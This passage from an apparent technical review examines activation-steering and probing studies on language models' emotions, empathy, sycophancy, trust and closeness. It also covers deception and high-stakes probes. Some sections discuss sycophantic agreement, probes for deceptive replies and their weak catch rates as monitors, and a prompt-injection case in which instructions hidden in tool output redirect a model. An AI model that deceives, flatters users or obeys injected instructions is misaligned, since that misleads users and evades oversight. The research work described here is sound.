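The valence direction contrasts contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity with distress, frustration, weariness and dread. The pleasant states are mostly calm and several of the unpleasant ones are tense, so the direction mixes valence with arousal, and the models might partly prefer calm zones to tense ones. Separating valence from arousal would require including excited pleasant states, or steering with each independently.

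### Whose state the hidden effect represents

The title of the paper suggests that a model acts on a state of its own. To test this, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model during her visits. The model's own choice shifted by almost the same amount as when it was steered during its own visits. The ratio of the shift from Maya's visits to the shift from the model's own was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. With differently worded questions, the ratios ranged from 0.64 to 1.22, and no model showed a consistently larger shift from its own visits.

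When both visitors appeared in one conversation, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own visits, with ratios of 0.88 and 0.80 in the two models tested. Its prediction of Maya's choice depended more on her visits. But steering also changed its prediction for Sam, who had visited neither zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence mainly attaches to the zone, as a good or bad quality that anyone choosing would take into account. This fits the earlier finding that emotion directions follow whichever emotion concept matters in the text, rather than a lasting state of one speaker.

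They also traced the effect through OLMo-2-32B's training. It was small in the base model, and most of it appeared during preference optimisation, which trains a model to give replies that people prefer. Yet valence directions computed at the different stages had cosines above 0.99 with one another. The direction was already present in the base model, and later training apparently connected it to choice. Kirin suspected that Ouro lacked this kind of connection for correct reasoning.

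In a further experiment, OLMo-2-32B could call a tool that cancelled the steering. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random directions. Here the steered text stayed visible to the model, so it may have been responding to its own gloomy replies.

### Whether lexical mediation conflicts with the fixed-text result

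Sun and colleagues attribute behaviour to the words that steering makes more likely, while Berg and Kaiser find an effect with every word fixed. The two results are compatible because the steering acts at different times. Sun and colleagues steer the model while it produces its answer, so steering can directly change the probability of the next word. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, steering is off when the model answers. The researchers also assign the labels at random, so neither zone has the more pleasant name on average. The "avoid" question also rules out a lasting tendency to output the steered zone's label.

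Lexical mediation therefore can't explain the fixed-text result, but it could still be right about tone. The two would conflict only if steering were supposed to work solely through word probabilities. Sun and colleagues allow that steering may also affect attention, which a model uses to read its cache, in ways they did not measure.

To measure both routes for sycophancy, researchers could steer only while the model reads the user's opinion, and then, in a separate run, only while it answers. A change in the first run would have to come through the cache, while a change in the second could come from steering directly affecting the choice of words in the answer. The same comparison would be informative for Claude's cheating under the "desperate" vector, where the wording showed no clear trace of desperation.

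## Steering empathy, sycophancy and closeness

Empathy, sycophancy and closeness all concern how a model treats the person it is talking to. Steering can change each of them, but it is hard to tell exactly what has changed, because each behaviour tends to appear alongside others in the training texts. For example, a reply that attends to someone's distress often sets the original task aside.

### Empathy or neglect of the task

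*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy as a willingness to leave a requested goal to meet someone's need, even when this harms the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of responses to five game scenarios that set up this conflict. In one scenario, the player is collecting coins and sees someone being harassed. One system prompt asked for a model that values human wellbeing and emotional connection, and the other asked for one that values efficiency and treats everything in the scenario as a variable to optimise.

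Cadile ran these texts through Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, an "uncensored" model without safety training. He computed the direction as the difference of means over 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15. At the best layer, the AUROC was 1.00 for Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 for Dolphin, whose probe misranked one of the 225 possible pairings of the test texts. Cadile describes no test on a scenario missing from the training pairs, so these scores are little evidence of how well the probes work in new situations.

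The two prompts vary empathy and task focus together. If $e$ is the direction for empathy and $t$ the direction for task focus, the empathetic texts contain $e - t$ and the others contain $-e + t$, so the difference of means is $2(e - t)$. There are no texts where the player helps the victim and still finishes the task, or where the player does neither. Without them, the data can't separate empathy from neglect of the task. A player who ignored both the victim and the task would score as more empathetic than one who ignored the victim but kept collecting coins.

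Cadile also suggests that the probe may measure "absence of task focus", because all the scores on a second set of texts were negative, with the empathetic texts only less negative than the rest. The wording of the prompts is a much better reason to suspect this than the negative scores are. Activations can share a large common component, as Jeong found, and if it points slightly away from the probe's direction, every score will be negative whatever the direction represents.

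The second set was 12 texts written by Phi-3, which people scored 0, 1 or 2 for empathy. The Phi-3 probe's correlation with these scores was 0.71, but with so few texts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.91. The Qwen and Dolphin probes had correlations of −0.06 and 0.18, and classified only 5 and 7 of the 12 texts correctly. The human scores also apply to written responses rather than to moves in an actual game.

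The probes' disagreement suggests that the near-perfect scores for Qwen and Dolphin do not carry over to new texts. Cadile instead attributes it to each model storing empathy along a different direction. That would matter if a probe had to work on another model's activations, but each probe must have used its own model's, because Phi-3's vectors have 3,072 entries and Qwen's have 3,584. Probes that detect empathy should agree about a text however each model stores it.

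### What keyword removal and random vectors exclude

To test whether the probe depended on vocabulary, Cadile removed 41 empathy-related words, such as "compassion" and "understanding", from the test texts, with an average of 13.5 replacements per pair. Phi-3's AUROC stayed at 1.00, so the probe doesn't depend on those words at test time. But words like "objective" and "efficiently" presumably stayed in, and a probe that detects task focus could still use them. Cadile did not run this check on Qwen or Dolphin.

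A second check compared the probe with 100 random directions. Their average AUROC was 0.50, and only 5% scored above 0.857. This rules out a test so easy that almost any direction would pass. The spread is revealing, though. If the two groups of 15 texts did not differ systematically, the standard deviation of the AUROC would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{31}{12 \cdot 15 \cdot 15}} \approx 0.11$$

It was 0.24, so the groups probably differ along many directions, as we would expect from prompts that change the goal, tone and vocabulary together. Cadile used the random directions only for detection, so the study doesn't show how steering along a random direction with the same strength would affect the models' replies.

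### What the steering success rates mean

Steering succeeded in 65.3% of cases in Qwen and 61.7% in Phi-3, averaged over layers and three scenarios. Cadile steered Qwen at eight strengths, four in each direction, and the reported rates for single scenarios are all multiples of one eighth. Each strength therefore probably counted as one trial, which succeeded if empathy moved in the intended direction. By that measure, a useless vector would succeed about half the time, which is not far below 65.3%.

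In a scenario about suicide, both models scored exactly 50% at the layers listed. Cadile interprets this as resistance to manipulation when safety is at stake. A simpler possibility is that the models already responded with high empathy, so the half of the steering strengths that push towards more empathy could add little.

Dolphin succeeded 94.4% of the time when steered towards empathy, but steering it away from empathy produced empty replies or the word "move" over and over. Cadile suggests that safety training makes models more robust to steering. However, the two models were not steered equally hard. At layer 16, the average gap between the two groups of texts along the direction was 12.34 in Qwen and 1.68 in Dolphin. The largest steering strength moved Qwen by 1.6 times its gap (strength 20) and Dolphin by 6.0 times its gap (strength 10). This difference doesn't explain why Dolphin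 failed in only one direction, but it makes the comparison poor evidence about safety training.

The sample replies have the same ambiguity as the training data. When steered away from empathy, Qwen noted the harassment but put the coins first. When steered towards empathy, it went to help the victim. Steering along $e - t$ would produce both replies even if most of the effect came from $t$.

### Empathy has parts that compete

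Empathy has several components even when it doesn't conflict with a task. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a scheme that scores replies to people seeking support from 0 to 2 on each of three components: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking about it. They computed a difference of means for each component and steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at layer 15.

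Each direction raised its own score in all three models, but usually lowered another component's score. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards questions raised the score for questions by 0.57 and lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23, perhaps because the questions replaced the acknowledgement. The directions for interpreting and asking were partly opposed, with cosines from −0.45 to −0.53. An overall empathy direction would average over components that conflict with each other.

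The size of the effect also depended on the scorer. When Ha and colleagues steered Llama strongly towards interpretation, the score from a classifier trained on human labels rose by 1.08, from a baseline of 0.46. GPT-5-mini's score for the same replies, using the same rubric, rose by 0.07. It had already given the unsteered replies 1.88 out of 2, which left almost no room for an increase. Without human ratings, we can't tell which scorer is closer to what a distressed reader would notice.

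### Agreement with users who are right

A vector that makes a model agree less with false claims might also make it agree less with true ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement. If a user states a belief about 18 − 12 and then asks for the answer, agreeing is sycophantic when the belief is wrong and genuine when it is right.

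| | User says 6 (true) | User says 5 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Model repeats the user's answer | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model gives another answer | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

In both kinds of agreement, the model repeats what the user said, and the only difference is whether the claim is true. A direction for agreement in general should therefore affect both kinds, while a direction for sycophancy should affect only agreement with false claims. Comparisons with neutral or random text cannot distinguish these two directions.

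The questions came from nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight adapted from Marks and Tegmark's work on truth. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions where the model knew the answer, meaning that it gave the answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and clearly preferred it to any alternative. They also added *sycophantic praise* to some replies, such as calling a maths professor brilliant for asking about 18 − 12. Other replies contained lukewarm remarks, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a comment about the user.

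In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Probes separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97 in the middle layers. The praise direction was nearly orthogonal to both agreement directions throughout.

For steering, the table gives the average change over all layers in percentage points. The first number is the change in the targeted behaviour, and the second is the larger of the changes in the other two.

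| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The filter on the questions makes the two rows for agreement hard to interpret, although steering looks very selective in these figures. Without steering, the model agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single direction for agreement would give the same result. Adding it would raise sycophantic agreement while genuine agreement stayed near its maximum, and subtracting it would lower genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

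A harder test avoids most of this problem. It steered Qwen3-30B at one layer on 2,451 questions based on TruthfulQA, without filtering the questions by what the model knew.

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
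| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |

The effects are small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment. Still, steering towards genuine agreement increased it by nearly half and left sycophantic agreement almost unchanged, which is hard to explain if the model represents both with a single direction.

### Selective steering without a separate mechanism

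Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the behaviours have distinct representations that researchers can steer independently. A simpler structure could also explain the results for the two kinds of agreement. The model could have one feature for agreeing with the user, $a$, and an orthogonal feature for the truth of the reply, $t$. In balanced data, the direction for sycophantic agreement would be proportional to $a - t$ and the direction for genuine agreement to $a + t$. Their cosine follows the formula given earlier for "happy" and "sad", with $a$ as the shared part and $t$ as the part with opposite signs. If the truth feature is 7% as long as the agreement feature, the cosine is 0.99, and if it is 93% as long, the cosine is 0.07. A truth feature that grows with depth, as truth directions often do, would therefore reproduce both measurements.

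It could also explain the selective steering. Adding $a - t$ pushes the model to agree and to say something false. Both effects favour repeating a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true and may cancel. Researchers could test this by steering with $a$ and $t$ separately. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to reduce sycophancy, but selective steering does not by itself show that the model has a separate mechanism for sycophancy.

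The case for separating praise from agreement is stronger, since the praise direction hardly overlaps with the others. However, the test for praise classified the adjective the model gave when it had to complete the phrase "you are", so it doesn't measure how often the model flatters users unprompted.

### Persona vectors and borrowed roles

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a separate vector for each character trait they studied, including sycophancy. Their automated pipeline takes a written description of a trait, generates responses that do and don't show the trait, filters them and computes a vector from the difference. They used the vectors to monitor traits and to change them.

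If the contrasting responses used to build a steering vector mix agreement with praise, the vector will change both. So, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, the success of a single sycophancy vector doesn't show that sycophancy is a single behavior.

A vector can reduce sycophancy even if it was built without data about sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared existing vectors for playing a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The comparison used philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion. The role vectors achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, although they were nearly at right angles to it.

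Steering Gemma with random vectors had little effect, so the directions of the role vectors mattered. In Qwen, random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger. Qwen chose the user's side 84% of the time without steering, so anything that made its choices more random would lower that figure.

Philosophical opinions have no agreed answers, so Kelkar and colleagues could not use genuine agreement as a control. Instead, they gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. When steered with the sceptic and judge vectors, Qwen still answered all 16 correctly, so these vectors did not make it contradict everything, at least on this small, easy set.

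### An assistant's trust in what it reads

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studied the assistant's trust in its user. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations in which the user makes a claim the assistant can't check, such as having a professional qualification. Each conversation has two helpful replies, one that relies on the claim and one that doesn't. Because both replies complete the request, the trust direction can't simply represent refusal.

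The vectors were trained with *bidirectional preference optimisation*, which adjusts a vector until adding it makes one reply in each pair more likely and subtracting it makes the other more likely. Steering both raised and lowered trust in all six models tested. It worked on both the user's message and the assistant's reply, although the vectors trained for these two positions had low cosine similarity.

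Lasnier and colleagues then used the vectors trained on user messages to defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as a bank statement. Lowering trust in both user messages and tool outputs cut the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 33.6% to 7.1%. When they steered only the user's messages, the attacks succeeded as often as before. The vector therefore seems to represent something like "rely on this text", and where researchers add it determines which text the model trusts.

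The trust vectors were nearly at right angles to known directions for refusal and sycophancy, and steering along those directions did not reproduce the results. This is useful evidence that the trust vectors are distinct from refusal and sycophancy, though the researchers accept that doubt or sycophancy may still be mixed in.

### Warmth without agreement

Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat. Subtracting a sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy from 85% to 46%, but it also lowered warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. When they also added a warmth vector, warmth rose only to 30%. Their method for decoupling the two vectors recovered more of the lost warmth, but not all of it, bringing warmth to between 42% and 43% with sycophancy at 51.5%. This resembles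 the trade-off under Claude's "loving" vector.

Changing the model's weights can produce the same trade-off. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to reply more warmly, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*). *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is the cause. It tests more selective prompts, including one telling the model to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts.

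Steering a model to be colder can also make it avoid simple questions. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, made a chat character more distant by increasing the activation of one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B. Three models rated the character's distance on a five-point scale, giving averages of 2.6 to 3.0, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 without steering and 1.2 to 2.0 when random neurons were pushed equally hard. In a small blind comparison, human judgement supported the direction of the effect, but many pairs of replies seemed about equally distant. When asked for 9 times 6, the steered character answered in only one of three trials and avoided the question in the other two, while the unsteered character always answered correctly.

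### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how steering a model for closeness affects people. They use "relationship-seeking" to mean human-like cues, such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, together with efforts to build a bond, such as gradual self-disclosure.

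They generated 16,141 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and trained vectors by bidirectional preference optimisation. They chose one of 32 candidate vectors, for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, because it changed the behaviour strongly and did little harm to coherence. In a calibration study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as steering increased, with no significant trend in coherence.

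The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five steering strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or UK politics. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The table compares people assigned to positive strengths with those assigned to negative ones in the four-week trial.

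| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Finds the model engaging | +7.4 |
| Likes the model | +5.4 |
| Finds the model helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Is sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feels understood | +10.3 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Sees the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

The advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness about the conversations ending grew over the month, and faster with relationship-seeking models. Despite this attachment, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

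An LLM judge could not have supplied these results, because it can score how relationship-seeking a reply sounds but not whether someone will tire of such replies or miss them afterwards. The model seemed more relationship-seeking with each increase in steering strength, but people's attachment and engagement peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. A researcher with only the judge's scores would have expected the strongest steering to produce the most attachment.

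Most of these outcomes are self-reports, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the model, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

Steering also made the treatment hard for participants to undo. In simulated conversations where the user asked the model to change its manner, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while prompted models' scores moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

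Participants were randomly assigned, so the vector caused the differences in the table, but it is unclear which of its effects on the model was responsible. Sycophancy rose with steering strength, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so some participants may have become attached because the model agreed with them rather than because of its relationship-seeking behavior. A future trial could test this by adding a group whose model is equally sycophantic but not relationship-seeking.

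## Factual and social behaviours tested in the same pipeline

Experiments on truth have differed from those on emotions and relationships in far more than their targets. The main results on steering truth came from comparing the probabilities of two words, while the trial on closeness used a different model and asked people how attached they felt to it after four weeks. If the methods work better for one target than for the other, the reason may be the target, the model, the data or the measure of success.

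Bajwa and Poesio removed most of these differences. They used the same procedure to study deception, high-stakes awareness and sycophancy in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested directions both as probes and as steering vectors. They wanted to know whether logistic regression works better for detection and difference of means works better for steering across all three behaviours, a pattern called the read/write dissociation.

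### Three behaviours and five probes

The deception probes are trained on the pairs described earlier, in which the same unfinished fact follows an instruction to be honest or deceptive. High-stakes awareness concerns whether a situation could have serious consequences. Its training texts are 3,000 short messages written by GPT-4o, such as a request for help with a dam that may fail. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio reused Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, in which a professor states a belief and the assistant agrees or disagrees.

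The out-of-distribution tests differ in difficulty. The high-stakes probes are trained on short synthetic messages and tested on 2,984 real conversations. The sycophancy probes are trained on claims about cities, translations, companies and other topics, then tested on arithmetic claims that follow the same template. A higher score for sycophancy is therefore not evidence that models represent it more clearly.

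The researchers also compared *last-token*, *mean* and *attention* pooling, the three ways of handling several tokens mentioned earlier. Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight:

$$\bar h = \sum_i w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, and $q$ is a learned vector that gives useful tokens large weights. Training fits $q$ together with a logistic regression, so attention pooling has no difference-of-means version, which leaves five probes per behaviour.

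### Which probe reads best

The table gives AUROCs on the out-of-distribution tests.

| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | **0.879** |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | **0.722** | **0.774** | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

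Logistic regression probes work best for deception and high stakes, and difference-of-means probes work best for sycophancy, but this difference disappears when pooling is held fixed. With mean pooling, logistic regression does best on all three behaviours. With last-token pooling, difference of means does clearly better on deception and sycophancy and ties on high stakes. The behaviours differ mainly in which tokens carry the signal.

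In the sycophancy data, a sycophantic reply is "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and an honest one is "I think 18 − 12 = 6". The text before the answer is identical in both, and so are its activations, because information flows only forwards. Averaging over the 11 tokens the probe reads therefore divides a difference at one token by 11, while the rest of the template adds only variation between questions. A last-token probe instead reads the token just after the answer. In a real conversation, by contrast, any sentence may reveal that the stakes are high, and both last-token probes rank lowest on the high-stakes test.

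The deception column combines two different test sets. In AI Liar (54 examples), as in the training data, the same answer can be honest or deceptive depending on the scenario. Difference of means with mean pooling scores highest on this set, at 0.992. In Roleplaying (742 examples), the honest and deceptive replies are worded differently, and logistic regression scores highest, at only 0.706. Roleplaying dominates the combined score because it is larger, and the confidence intervals of the two best probes overlap, so logistic regression has only a slim advantage for deception.

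None of these probes would make a good monitor. With each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best probe catches 7.5% of the deceptive texts, 7.3% of the high-stakes ones and 20% of the sycophantic ones. Studies of 70B models reported much higher AUROCs on two of the same sets, with 0.964 against 0.706 on Roleplaying and about 0.96 against 0.755 for attention pooling on the real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gaps to model size. That is doubtful for high stakes, because the earlier study found only a small effect of size, with scores of 0.887 at 8B and 0.916 at 70B. Bajwa and Poesio's smaller training sample or their changes to the procedure may matter more.

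### An echo could explain the sycophancy score

A probe that detects only whether the assistant repeats the user's claim could score well on this data. To discourage that, the honest class includes cases where the user is right and the assistant agrees, which make up 29% of its training examples. The share in the arithmetic test is not stated, but suppose it is the same. A pure echo detector would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of honest replies that contradict the user, and tie with the other 29%. Its AUROC would be

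$$0.71 \times 1 + 0.29 \times 0.5 = 0.855$$

The best probe scored 0.879 on arithmetic. If it separated agreement from disagreement perfectly, its AUROC for telling sycophantic from genuine agreement would be $(0.879 - 0.71)/0.29 = 0.58$, little better than chance. On held-out examples from the training topics, it scored 0.976, which gives 0.92 by the same calculation. On familiar topics, the probe evidently detects more than agreement, but this ability may not carry over to arithmetic.

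Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut. A simple check would be to compute the AUROC on sycophantic and genuine agreements alone. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the two with near-perfect accuracy in a larger model, so a model can encode the difference, but it is unknown whether these probes use it on new topics.

### Changing a judgement and changing behaviour

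The researchers steered with the two mean-pooled directions and the attention-pooled direction. They scaled steering strength as in the truth experiments, so +1 equals the full gap between the classes. They measured the result in two ways.

For the *readout*, the model reads a transcript in which the behaviour is absent and answers YES or NO when asked whether it is present. Steering acts only on the transcript. The score is the normalised indirect effect, here the share of the gap between negative and positive transcripts that steering closes. For the second measure, the model writes its own reply while steering acts on every token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rates the behaviour from 1 to 10. Ratings are averaged over 24 replies.

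The table shows both measures at +1, using Roleplaying for deception.

| Direction | Deception: readout | Deception: judge | High stakes: readout | High stakes: judge | Sycophancy: readout | Sycophancy: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 6.71 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Difference of means | 0.13 | 7.12 | 0.72 | 1.92 | −0.92 | 9.42 |
| Logistic regression, mean | −0.02 | 7.88 | 0.12 | 2.04 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
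| Logistic regression, attention | 0.09 | 7.75 | 0.25 | 1.71 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

By the readout, difference of means steers best for deception and high stakes, and the attention-pooled direction steers best for sycophancy, which is the reversal Bajwa and Poesio report. By the judge's ratings at this strength, logistic regression is slightly ahead for deception and high stakes, and difference of means is far ahead for sycophancy. The first two differences are too small to mean much with 24 replies. But the ratings show that the steering half of the dissociation is based on the model's verdict about a transcript, not on its own behaviour.

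The one clear exception is on high-stakes messages like those in training, where steering at +2 along the difference-of-means direction raised the judged behaviour score from 4.08 to 7.54, while the other two directions reached only about 5.3. On these messages the dissociation extends to behaviour, though coherence was only 3.42 out of 10.

The strangest result was for sycophancy at +1, where the model became more confident that the transcripts were not sycophantic while its own replies became almost completely sycophantic. The attention-pooled direction moved the readout towards sycophancy but left the model's replies as honest as before. Bajwa and Poesio conclude that a monitor should be judged by the model's perception and an intervention by the model's behaviour.

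The two effects of difference of means need not conflict, however. If steering made the model treat the professor's false claim as true, the model would repeat the claim, which the judge counts as sycophancy. Given a transcript in which the assistant contradicts the professor, the model would treat the assistant as correcting someone who is right, and would rate it as less likely to be sycophantic. A direction for "the claim is true" could therefore produce both effects without representing deference.

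The higher sycophancy rating at +1 may instead have come from replies that were breaking down. Their coherence fell from 8.17 to 4.17, and a damaged reply that repeats the user's number would still get a high sycophancy rating. The effect was absent at +0.5, where the sycophancy rating was 1.12, and at +2, where both the rating and coherence fell to 1.00. A strength of +1 is also greater than it sounds, because the researchers steered five consecutive layers, each by a full gap between the classes, and these additions accumulate in the residual stream. The study did not test random directions of the same size, which would help distinguish an effect of the direction from general damage.

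Bajwa and Poesio did not test the best sycophancy detector as a steering vector. They excluded last-token directions because steering acts on every token. This left them comparing an attention-pooled direction, which can concentrate on the answer, with two that average over the answer and the template. Steering with the last-token difference of means would show whether the reversal comes from sycophancy or from this choice of directions.

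The readout can't be used to rank the behaviours by steerability either, because it is scaled by the gap between the unsteered model's answers on the two kinds of transcript. Large effects therefore partly reflect a small gap. On the familiar high-stakes messages, steering with difference of means moved the readout from −4.30 to +1.57, a range of 5.87 times the gap. The probability of YES minus that of NO can only vary from −1 to 1, so the gap can be at most $2/5.87 = 0.34$.

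### Why the best layers differ

For each behaviour, the researchers chose one layer for detection and a block of five neighbouring layers for steering.

| Behaviour | Detection layer (of 32) | Steering block |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

They suggest that detection moves to later layers as the property becomes more complex. Deception needs a single contrast between two instructions, while sycophancy requires the model to combine the reply with the truth of the user's claim. The match between the detection and steering layers for deception may be partly accidental, since detection was nearly perfect from layer 11 to layer 20 and the rule was to take the earliest of the best layers. Difference of means also determined both layer choices for every behaviour, so the other directions might have done better at different layers.

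A similar gap appears in models that also process sound or images. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering usually works best before detection peaks, when the representation is stable but does not yet determine which word the model will produce. In MiniCPM, one of the models tested, steering peaked late instead.

Simple factual completions show a different order. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a small neural network could read the next item in a sequence, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers with 91% accuracy. Steering had an effect at layer 24 but not at layer 13. The difference may come from the tasks. A factual completion needs only the next word, which a late layer can change directly. In Bajwa and Poesio's readout, steering alters the transcript and the model answers at a later token, so steering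 must happen early enough for attention in later layers to carry the change to that token.

### The dissociation in other studies

In Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs for deception, the fact is true in both versions and only the assistant's instructed intention differs, so deception is not a purely factual variable. High-stakes awareness concerns a situation, and sycophancy depends on both a fact and a person. The study compares these three behaviours fairly closely, but it doesn't compare truth with a relationship. That comparison would require a fourth set of plain true and false statements.

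Other studies find a gap between detection and steering for both factual and social behaviours. For hallucination, which is close to a factual behaviour, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that separated fake cases from real ones perfectly, but the direction that steered the model towards refusing had an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector. For output format, one direction worked for both detection and steering. Among social behaviours, Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, fitted directions for five personality traits to descriptions of 406 fictional characters. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) summarises their result as effective probes but weaker steering vectors.

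The advantage of difference of means for steering is less general. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. Difference of means and a linear probe detected the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940, but scored 0.239 and 0.098 out of 2 for steering. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 for detection, so many of these concepts were probably easy to recognise from vocabulary. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 concepts and found that the advantage depended on the model. In Qwen3-1.7B, difference of means succeeded 18.7% of the time and the probe's weights 10.7%, but the probe's weights did slightly better in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. These rates average over all steering strengths, including many that were too weak or too strong.

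### Whether social concepts are harder to steer

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered truthfulness, personality and emotion in the same three models. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B on scales from 0 to 100. The figures in brackets are the share of the remaining distance to 100 that steering closed. The last column uses their own method, which removes directions along which other concepts vary more than the target does.

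| Target | No steering | Difference of means | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 79.5 | 84.8 (26%) | 92.2 (62%) |
| Personality | 60.7 | 77.2 (42%) | 82.4 (55%) |
| Emotion | 23.2 | 78.9 (73%) | 89.4 (86%) |

Emotion is the easiest target by either method, unsurprisingly, since a judge only has to recognise it in a short piece of writing. Truthfulness scores lower than personality with difference of means but higher with the other method, so the ranking of the targets depends partly on how researchers find the direction. The scores also measure different things. The truthfulness score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, while the emotion and personality scores are ratings of how strongly the text expresses the target.

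In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) argue that steering works better for dispositions than for knowledge. They tested steering on 50 behaviours at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored an average of 90.8 on personality traits and 71.3 on undesirable behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie. Prompting scored 89.1 on the public figures, so the model had the knowledge but steering failed to bring it out.

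This is weaker evidence about facts than the title suggests. Imitating Marie Curie requires a voice, a biography and a field of expertise, whereas a truth direction only has to change whether the model judges a statement true. The comparison with prompting also includes no unsteered scores, which matters because a chat model may already seem agreeable and conscientious without steering. Coherence was much lower under steering, averaging 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 under prompting.

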